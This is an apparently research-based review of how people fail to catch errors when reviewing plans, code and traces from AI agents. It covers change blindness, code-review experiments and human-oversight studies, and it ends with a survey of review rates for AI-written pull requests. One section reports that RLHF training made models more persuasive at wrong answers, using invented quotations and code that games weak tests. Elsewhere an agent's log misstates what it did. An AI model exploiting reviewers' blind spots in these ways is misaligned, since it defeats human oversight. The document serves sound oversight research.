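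Suppose an engineer asks for a plan that moves customers to the new server in small batches. The agent writes a plan that moves them all in one night, and explains in the introduction that this avoids the cost of running two servers. If the engineer has to state on the approval form why the approach is suitable, they may write something sensible about costs. A written reason therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer has compared the plan with the request. Engineers who have argued for the batches in a meeting should do better than the people in these experiments, since few people have firm reasons for preferring one stranger's face to another. They may do no better on details they mentioned only once.

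### The objection that text can be reread

Unlike the pedestrian, who couldn't look at the first man again, an engineer can reopen the first draft or use a program to list every altered line. If people miss changes because they no longer remember what they first saw, most of these findings should not apply to a team that keeps its drafts.

Failure of memory is only one possible cause, however. Simons (2000), in *Current Approaches to Change Blindness*, sets out five:

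- The new view replaces the old one in memory.
- People remember the first view and don't take in the details of the second.
- They store hardly any detail, because they can always look again.
- They mix features of both views into one memory.
- They remember both views but never compare them.

Simons thinks that each explanation fits some of the results but none fits them all. The last one matters most for plan review, because a reviewer can keep the old draft and still not compare it with the new one. The evidence for it includes preliminary results from another experiment with pedestrians, in which a passing group secretly took away a basketball the experimenter was holding. Only three people mentioned the missing ball when asked whether anything had changed. But when asked directly whether the experimenter had been holding a basketball, more than half said yes, and some could describe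 its unusual colours. Mitroff, Simons and Levin later came to the same view in *Nothing compares 2 views*, that people can miss a change even though they still have access to the information that changed.

In the flicker experiments, each version of the picture returned about every 1.3 seconds. People could look at both again as often as they liked, but they still needed many cycles to find the change. Rensink and colleagues favoured the first explanation, in which new views overwrite whatever people haven't attended to. Under either explanation, seeing both versions again doesn't help much until the person looks at the right part of each.

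People can detect changes in short texts very well when comparing is their only task. In *Change detection*, people read pairs of sentences in which a noun might change, for example from "flower" to "rose" or "plant". Those who read both sentences in English noticed nearly every change. Other studies found more misses. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) reports that how much of a word's meaning readers retained depended on whether the sentence put the word in focus. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues used the same method in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load* to test whether harder sentences also affect detection. A plan has hundreds of words that could change, so near-perfect results with pairs of sentences don't show how well a reviewer would do.

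A program that compares drafts can find altered lines without relying on the reviewer's memory or attention, which removes much of the problem when the agent has edited a plan lightly. The reviewer still has to choose which earlier draft to compare and recognise which changes matter. The comparison is much less useful when the agent has rewritten the whole plan, because nearly every line will differ. *Change detection* included a somewhat similar task, in which bilingual people read the first sentence in English and the second in French, so they had to compare meanings. They were more likely to notice a change if the word was in focus or if its replacement was unrelated, which suggests that a small change of meaning in a minor clause is the hardest to catch.

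The objection is weaker for inattentional blindness and choice blindness, because the radiologists could scroll back and forth through the scan, and people in the moral survey had the reversed statement on the page in front of them. A program can compare a plan with the request only if somebody wrote the request down in enough detail, and the engineer may have mentioned the small batches in a conversation that the agent has since summarised. Comparing drafts also will not reveal a fault that was in the first draft. If that draft deletes the backup after one day but needs it on day three, every later draft can contain the same two steps.

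## Experiments on code review: defects spread over several places

Before a change becomes part of a shared program, another programmer usually reads it and decides whether to accept it. This practice, called code review, resembles approving an agent's plan, because the reviewer judges a technical document and can stop it before it does harm. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes the usual steps. The programmer who wrote the change submits it with a short description. One or more reviewers compare the new version with the old one, comment on particular lines and discuss problems with the programmer. They then accept the change, reject it or ask for another version.

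Reviewers normally see only the altered fragments of the program, with a few unchanged lines around each. According to Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, the most popular tools group these fragments by file and sort the files alphabetically. Related fragments can therefore end up far apart, and files that the author didn't alter don't appear at all. This saves reading time, but an altered line may depend on an unaltered one. Suppose a reviewer receives this change to the script that cleans up old backups:

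```
nightly.py (changed)
-  delete_backups(max_age=720)
+  delete_backups(max_age=30)    # keep backups for 30 days

backups.py (unchanged, so the reviewer doesn't see it)
   def delete_backups(max_age):
       for backup in all_backups():
           if backup.age_in_hours > max_age:
               backup.delete()
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The function in the other file counts hours, so the old setting kept backups for 720 hours, or 30 days, and the new one deletes them after 30 hours. The change looks correct in its own file because the new line agrees with its comment, and the old figure of 720 looks like a mistake that the author has corrected. Like the conflict between steps 8 and 17 of the database plan, this is a delocalised defect, which people can see only by relating pieces that are far apart.

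### Guessing from the nearest lines

Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, studied how programmers misread scattered code. They used "plan" to mean a programming technique that carries out one intention, such as adding up a list of numbers. A plan is delocalised if its lines lie in different parts of the program. They filmed six professional programmers thinking aloud as they added a command to a 300-line personnel records program. The command had to restore a record the user had deleted earlier in the same session.

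One programmer used the existing delete routine as a model for restoring records. It added 1 to a counter documented as the number of changes to the database. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line. But the counter determined whether the main routine, which he wasn't looking at, saved the database at the end of the session. Restoring a record undoes a change, so the counter should have gone down. Because it went up instead, the program would save more often than necessary.

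Another line in the delete routine set a pointer to zero. An experienced programmer immediately explained it from the documentation, which said that zero meant no such record existed. The zero actually switched off a shortcut in a distant search routine. A programmer who found the line very confusing discovered this by tracing the pointer through the program. This fits the idea, from research on contradictory texts, that readers assume they understand until something interrupts them. The experienced programmer had a plausible explanation and so had no reason to keep looking.

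Letovsky and Soloway believe that programmers are most likely to leave an assumption unchecked when checking looks like a lot of work, the assumption is plausible and the matter seems unimportant. Step 8 of the database plan meets all three conditions. A reviewer would have to search the whole plan for the step's consequences, deleting old backups is a normal way to save storage, and storage costs seem minor next to the switch to a new server.

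The program's documentation was better than average, as some of the programmers remarked, but it described what the counter held and not its purpose. Letovsky and Soloway recommend documenting both, though they had not yet tested this remedy. In the database plan, step 3 could include a note that step 17 needs the backup until the switch has succeeded. Their six cases show how such misreadings arise, but not how often, and the study did not compare the program with a version that grouped the related lines together. The mistakes also made the program wasteful rather than wrong, so the programmers had little to alert them.

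### Which defects students missed

*Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2000) reports an experiment in which many of the hardest defects to find were delocalised. The experiment used object-oriented code, which divides a program into many small units that call on one another. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) gives the detailed results. Forty-one computer science students had up to two hours to inspect about 200 lines of code that extended a library lending system they had already worked on. The students were in two groups, each with its own copy of the code. Each copy contained ten defects, and only one defect appeared in both.

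The students found between six and seven of the ten defects on average. Nine of the 20 defects required information from outside the 200 lines. Detection rates for individual defects averaged 51% for these nine and 76% for the rest. Much of that gap comes from the defect that both groups had, which nobody found. It was a subtle fault in code that deleted items from a list while stepping through it. Without it, the average for defects that needed outside information rises to 65%.

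The division into local and delocalised defects was also rough. One defect classed as local was a call to the routine `purge` that came several lines too early. Students could notice this only if they knew what `purge` did, which the code showed further on. Only six of 18 students found the defect, five of them much later than its position in the code would suggest. Counting it as delocalised would widen the gap again.

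Some delocalised defects were easy to find because there were clues nearby. Two of them conflicted with the diagram of the system and with what students knew about libraries. In Dunsmore's second experiment, students inspected additions to a hotel booking system that contained 23 known defects. When they read without a prescribed method, the three defects that nobody found were all delocalised, but so was the one that the most students found (79%). That defect was a call to a routine that counted whole days, although the program had another for half days. Students may have noticed that nothing used the half-day routine, or that the code didn't match its specification.

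A reviewer of the database plan has no such clue. An unused backup would look odd, but step 17 uses the one from step 3, so the plan looks complete. Missing code was also hard to notice in the second experiment, where at most 46% of students found any given defect of omission. Dunsmore did not count false alarms in the first experiment, so its results show which defects students missed but not how well students told faulty code from sound code.

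### Memory and the size of a change

Professional programmers miss many defects too. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small change and two large ones to a text editor. The changes came from the editor's history, and the researchers added more defects. Participants worked in a browser, with the old code on the left and the new code on the right, and took as long as they wanted. The table gives average results. The separate rates for local and delocalised defects are calculated from the averages that Baum and colleagues report.

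| | Small change (31 lines) | Large changes (233 and 490 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| All defects found | 59% | 35% |
| Local defects found | 50% | 38% |
| Delocalised defects found | 76% | 27% |
| Time per review | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |

The small change contained only one delocalised defect, which developers found more often than the two local ones. The code passed a column's old and new positions to a function in the wrong order. The function and the call were in different files, but the tool showed them consecutively on the same page. The largest change contained two delocalised defects. Of the 25 developers who reviewed that change before the other large one, nine (36%) found the first of these two. Ten of the 25 had found the swap in the small change but missed this defect, and nobody did the reverse. Relating code in two files is therefore not always hard, and the amount of surrounding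 code matters a good deal.

Developers also read the large changes much faster. Dividing lines by minutes gives fewer than 4 lines a minute for the small change and about 9 and 21 for the large ones, though the largest contained a lot of moved code, which may need less attention. Baum and colleagues can't say whether developers missed more defects in the large changes because they were overloaded or because they chose to put in less effort. If overload was the cause, developers with poorer working memory should have lost the most accuracy, but the data showed no reliable sign of this.

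Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while processing it. In the experiment, 45 of the developers took a test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Developers with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects (Kendall's τ = 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1) but not more local ones (τ = −0.01). The first figure means that, leaving out ties, the developer with the higher score found more delocalised defects in roughly six out of ten pairs. The result supports the idea that people must hold two pieces of code in mind to notice a conflict between them. But there were only six delocalised defects, and some developers with high scores found few of them.

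Time spent reviewing was more strongly associated with finding delocalised defects (τ = 0.44) than with finding local ones (τ = 0.28). More time may help people connect distant pieces of code, or more motivated developers may stay longer and find more. A reviewer's time is easier to increase than their memory, but this experiment didn't test whether extra time would help. Baum and colleagues also varied the order of the fragments, with inconclusive results.

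Like the earlier studies with planted errors, these inspection experiments let researchers count the defects that reviewers missed. A team looking back at its own reviews can't do this, because it doesn't know about defects that nobody has found. The experiments also used working programs instead of trivia questions or short stories. However, Baum and colleagues' participants had never worked on the text editor and couldn't question the author. An engineer who remembered that `delete_backups` counts hours would catch the fault in the backup script at once.

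Other features of the experiment probably inflated detection rates. Each large change had nine or ten defects, far more than usual, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. Of the 92 developers who submitted the first review, only 50 completed all three, and those who dropped out had done worse on the small change.

### What ordinary reviews change

Baum and colleagues told participants to look only for code that would work incorrectly, but ordinary reviewers also consider whether code is clear and easy to maintain. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Beller and colleagues of the changes that programmers made to open-source projects in response to review. About three-quarters of these changes made the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation, and only about a quarter affected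 what the program did.

These figures suggest that a long list of comments is weak evidence that someone has checked whether a change works. A reviewer could propose clearer names for everything in `nightly.py` without opening `backups.py`. The figures don't prove that reviewers overlook faulty logic, since authors may have fixed most of it before the review.

### Code labelled as written by a language model

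Khojah and colleagues tested whether reviewers behave differently when they think a language model wrote the code. Each of 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as generated by "CodeForgeAI", a tool they had invented. They labeled each passage for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code itself can't explain the results.

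Eye tracking showed that participants looked longer at labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a more complicated 25-line passage, but made little difference for very short ones. It did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between points. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time without being more thorough, although many said in interviews that they had been more thorough.

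That conclusion depends heavily on one measure. Someone who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it, even if their eyes move the same distance afterwards. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Participants may also have looked longer because the label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, rather than because they distrusted AI.

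Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Seven of them treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. One engineer asked whether the author had intended the difference between the prompt and the code. Such a comparison could reveal that an agent has planned to move all customers in one night when the engineer asked for small batches.

Most participants (20 of 32) said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Among the rest, those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, and those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person would probably have a reason, whereas the same code from an AI would just seem strange. Reviewers who think this way may be less likely to assume that an odd step in an agent's plan has a good reason. That skepticism would not help them with steps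 8 and 17, because neither looks odd.

The researchers also removed code that depended on other files, to keep each review short and self-contained. Their results therefore can't show whether a reviewer who spends longer on a model's code also checks the unchanged files it relies on. Some participants thought language models were especially likely to make mistakes where parts of a program connect.

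## Experiments on people checking the work of AI agents

In nearly all the experiments described so far, participants checked material written by a person. Since 2024, researchers have also tested how well people check plans, code and answers from AI models. Most of these studies are small, but their results apply more directly to people reviewing AI plans. Some also recorded what people did while missing an error, which helps explain why they missed it.

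### Faulty code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function. Participants could read, run and edit the code, or ask the agent about it. Before handing the function over, they had to make it pass a set of automatic checks. They couldn't see what these checks tested, and the instructions warned that code could pass them and still be wrong.

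The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Of the six functions, two were correct, two failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did three more.

They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Success varied greatly from task to task:

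| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 |
| Report the latest status of each machine | Keeps the first reading in the file, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
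| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | The final sorting step separates them again | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch an agent's errors, because a different choice of defects could have made it much higher or lower.

The function for merging tags has the defect most like the conflict between steps 8 and 17 of the database plan. It correctly treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as one tag, but a later step undoes this. Half of the participants given this task fixed the defect. However, both steps were in one short function, and anyone who ran it with mixed capitals would see duplicate tags in the output. An engineer reading a migration plan can't run it as easily.

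Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

### Where the checking broke down

The billing task shows why a participant could test the code and still miss the defect. The function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds too. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

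| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. The second is a sensible test of cancellations, which the task asked for, but the code handles them correctly. A participant who ran the last test still had to realise that $50 was the wrong answer, correct the code and try it again. Participants could also find the defect by reading the code.

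Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 attempts at a silent defect through these stages, using the participants' messages, test runs and edits:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
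| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to check its own code. One participant said of the test cases and the required checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 attempts where they did produce such evidence.

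Most of the difficulty was therefore working out what to test. Similarly, readers of contradictory stories did better when a direct question pointed them to the conflict. For the database plan, asking which backups will exist on day three would be like testing a refund.

How active a reviewer is is a poor measure of how much they check. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described long exchanges with an agent in which they mostly gave replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A log of such a session would show the user constantly involved.

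Participants went beyond the required checks about as often in the second round (about 91% of the time) as in the first (92%). They recognised defects in 54% of attempts in the second round, up from 31% in the first, and this improvement was reliable after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Their choice of tests also seemed to improve, but less clearly.

Practice may explain some of this, but participants had also just learned how their first three solutions had fared. One of them concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Engineers seldom learn about silent defects this quickly, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary use. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the correct functions, so it is hard to tell how far participants had simply become more suspicious, although suspicion alone would not have fixed the code.

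### Confidence after a missed defect

In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programmers evidently show something like the illusion of knowing that psychologists found in readers of contradictory texts. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 for defects participants had fixed and 4.12 for defects they had missed. In the second round, after they had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, so seeing those results had hardly made them more cautious about what they had missed.

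Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they had fixed. Finding that defect may have led some of them to conclude that they had been thorough. Before using such ratings, a team would have to show that the ratings predict missed defects and that reviewers don't learn to give the answer their manager wants.

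Time seems to be a clearer sign of whether participants found the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went to repairing the defect after they had found it. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate who would find the defect.

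In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a larger group, 86 Python programmers who judged assertions written by an AI model. An assertion states what must be true at some point in a program, such as that a list is not empty. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If these figures are treated as simple accept-or-reject decisions, d′, a measure of how well the programmers told correct assertions from incorrect ones, is only about 0.6. Plain-English explanations did not help overall.

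This result is a reason to be cautious about relying on an agent's own list of what must still be true when each step begins. If the agent wrote that step 17 needs "a recent backup", but the step actually needs the backup from step 3, the reviewer would have to notice that the condition was wrong.

### After a visible failure

People who had just seen the agent fail seemed to check its next piece of work more carefully. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct function in between. The researchers suggest that the failure made participants more careful and that a single success was enough to make them relax.

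The second figure comes from only six people, and another comparison in the same experiment casts doubt on the explanation. When the silent defect came before the visible failure, participants caught it about 39% of the time. If the effect of the failure had merely worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%. The difference between the two sequences remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but chance or something about those six people probably made it larger. Across all sequences, a visible failure did not improve detection of later silent defects.

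The idea that one success can undo the effect of a failure on a reviewer's caution still deserves a larger test, because a fairly reliable agent succeeds many times between failures. If the idea is right, an engineer who catches a bad plan may be no more careful the next day than before catching it.

### Trust in plausible plans

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* judged finished code. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked people about plans before an agent carried them out. The analysis covers 248 people recruited online, who each worked on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a numbered plan for each task, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half could approve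 or correct each action as the agent worked. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

The simplest comparison uses the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, because they all judged the same versions. When the rates that He and colleagues report for each task are averaged, these people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones. These equal hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of zero, meaning they were no more likely to distrust a flawed plan than a sound one.

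That comparison makes participants look worse than they were, since a plan the researchers classed as flawed could still work. The plan for paying off a credit card had at least one step that didn't match the action the task needed, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when it ran the plan without help, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. All the flawed plans were also for tasks that people considered risky, although this should have made participants more suspicious of them.

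The currency plan is a fairer test. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one main step. A tutorial had explained that the agent could carry out only one action per main step, so the unedited plan always failed by leaving out one exchange. Yet between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. The plan listed both exchanges, and to see the problem, participants had to compare the step with a rule they had learned a few minutes earlier, which makes the task similar to the Moses illusion.

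Allowing people to edit the plans did not solve the problem. The currency task succeeded for only 10% to 13% of those who could edit. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Some participants also damaged sound plans. When the agent ran the alarm plan without supervision, it succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% after participants had had the chance to change it. Editing took more mental effort and left people less confident, but it did not make their trust better match the quality of the plans.

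Supervising the agent's actions helped in one task, which involved a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each action, the success rate rose from about 6% to 23%. They could compare the itinerary with the dates and places in the request, which is easier than judging whether a general plan will work.

### Reading what an agent has done

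*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that participants in its preliminary study typically compared the agent's final screen with what they expected, and looked for a faulty step only if something was wrong. Some then overlooked the original mistake because the agent had carried on working and they expected it to correct itself. Checking the final screen would not reveal the deleted backup, because the new server would look fine.

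*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether a better trace would help people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace includes the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust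 it."

In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order, but the browser showed only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Both facts were available, as they are in a contradictory text, but the participant had to look in two places and compare them.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a written answer with links to the supporting screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wanted no guest passes. In the second study, participants used these displays to judge answers from a GPT-4o agent, and they could also consult the full trace.

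| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Answer with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People judged both right and wrong answers most accurately with the display of requirements and assumptions, so greater suspicion can't explain its advantage. The choice of tasks might explain it, because each display came with its own three tasks. If the flowchart's tasks happened to contain subtler errors, people would have done worse with the flowchart for that reason alone. People also spent longer with the list of requirements and went back to the full trace more often.

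### "Reasonable" steps and wrong answers

The participants' explanations may be more useful than the percentages. When people accepted a wrong answer in the second study, the most prominent reason they gave, cited by six of the 12 participants, was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done the same. Four people pointed to the presence of supporting evidence.

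These participants were judging whether the agent had taken steps that a sensible person would take. This can reveal a bad approach, and six participants used the agent's process to find errors or gaps. But it doesn't reveal a good approach carried out badly, or sensible steps that conflict. For example, backing up a database, clearing out old files, switching servers and restoring the backup if the switch fails looks like a reasonable process, even if clearing out the files deletes the backup. The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, also had the lowest detection rate.

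For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers from the agent, which ran on GPT-5, with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

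| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. By these counts, overall accuracy rose slightly with the new interface, from 73% to 77%, only because participants accepted two more correct answers, and they did not catch any more errors.

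With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, but with the new interface they were equally confident in both. A manager therefore couldn't use low confidence under the new interface to decide which answers needed a second look.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Automatic lists could contain the same error. For example, an agent that missed the conflict between steps 8 and 17 would tick "backup available if the switch fails".

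With so few participants, both effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved includes it. Participants could use a browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't take so much trouble in everyday life.

The interface did make the agent's assumptions easier to find. Participants liked seeing them, and some used them to find errors in the second study. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete. A list of what a plan leaves untested would help with this problem, but it would include the database plan's missing restore test only if somebody had thought of that test.

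### Training that rewards convincing errors

An agent's errors might be hard to catch partly because of how developers train the underlying model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters miss certain kinds of errors, the training can reward the model for making them.

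Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged the work of two small models from 2023, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The judges did not know whether the work came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

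The training made the models more persuasive but barely more accurate. In two versions of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. People spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

After the training, the arguments for wrong answers were more often consistent, sometimes with the help of invented quotations. Before it, one argument had begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and the reader noticed. Such training could therefore remove the contradictions that a careful reader might catch while leaving the conclusion wrong, so the reader would have to check the argument against the story.

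The programs had changed in a similar way. They were harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the three to five tests a reviewer wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its fault was easy to find. The training reward helps explain this. Wen and colleagues had found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. When they instead rewarded fully correct answers and programs, people's acceptance of wrong ones rose much less.

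Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the story task. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the stories. As a result, the model answering the questions could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how right they sounded.

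Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one version of the story task. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators can't check everything either. But their paper had not mentioned these limits and had presented the set-up as standard practice.

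The critique does not refute all of the original findings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers, or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems too. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the critique casts doubt on how often normal training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

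### Plans with conflicts between distant steps

None of these studies tested whether people notice that two distant steps of a long plan conflict. The programming tasks involved single functions, including the one with the tag-sorting defect. The plans in He and colleagues' experiment were short enough for an online study, and the fault in the currency plan was in one step. After the agent finished each browser task, people judged whether its answer was correct.

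*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because the researchers planted errors in the plans themselves. Participants reviewed an AI model's plans for writing tasks, some of which had a missing step, an unnecessary step or steps in the wrong order. An ordering error, like the conflict in the database plan, lies in the relation between steps. But different tasks contained different kinds of error, so it is hard to separate the difficulty of spotting each kind from the difficulty of the task.

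The age of the models doesn't change the finding that people trusted a plan that could not work, but it makes it harder to predict how often reviewers would miss the errors of current agents, which may be rarer and less obvious. A newer agent would probably not put two currency exchanges into one step, and may make fewer of the kinds of mistakes that participants caught easily.

Engineers might do better than these participants because they know their own systems and have more to lose. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. But engineers might also do worse, because their plans are longer and probably far fewer than half of those plans are flawed.

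Researchers could base the missing experiment on the database plan. Engineers would review long plans for a system they know. In some, the switch to the new server would happen on day three, after the clean-up had deleted the backup. In others, the switch would happen on day one, and every other step would be the same. Researchers could count how often engineers objected to each version and calculate how well the engineers could tell a fatal conflict from a harmless pair of steps.

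## Records and surveys of review in working software teams

Participants in the experiments knew they were being studied, and researchers had usually planted the faults. Records of ordinary review show what people do outside a test. On sites such as GitHub, programmers and agents propose changes to shared code as pull requests, and the site logs each comment, approval and merge. The logs cover hundreds of thousands of changes, but researchers can rarely tell from them how many faults the reviewers missed.

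### Whether reviewers skip AI-written changes

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations with public AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as AI-written if it had a label left by an AI tool (such as "Generated with Claude Code"), came from a coding agent's own account, or used a branch whose name began with a known agent prefix such as `codex/`.

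By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had one of these marks. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no mark and some ways of merging erase it. The "non-AI" group therefore includes an unknown number of AI-written changes, which may hide part of any difference between the groups.

In June 2026, someone other than the author had reviewed 78.8% of merged non-AI changes and 71.2% of merged AI changes. These figures count every change equally, so the busiest projects dominate them. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated a rate for each project and averaged the rates, giving more weight to projects with more regular contributors. The gap then vanished, with rates of 78.2% and 78.1%. An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen:

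| | Regular contributors | AI changes | Non-AI changes | Share reviewed, of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Project B | 1 | 300 | 100 | 30% |

People reviewed 45% of the AI changes and 84% of the others if every change counts equally, although neither project treats the two kinds differently. Weighted by contributors, both rates are about 85%. The real gap probably arose in a similar way, with many AI changes coming from busy projects that review a smaller share of all their changes.

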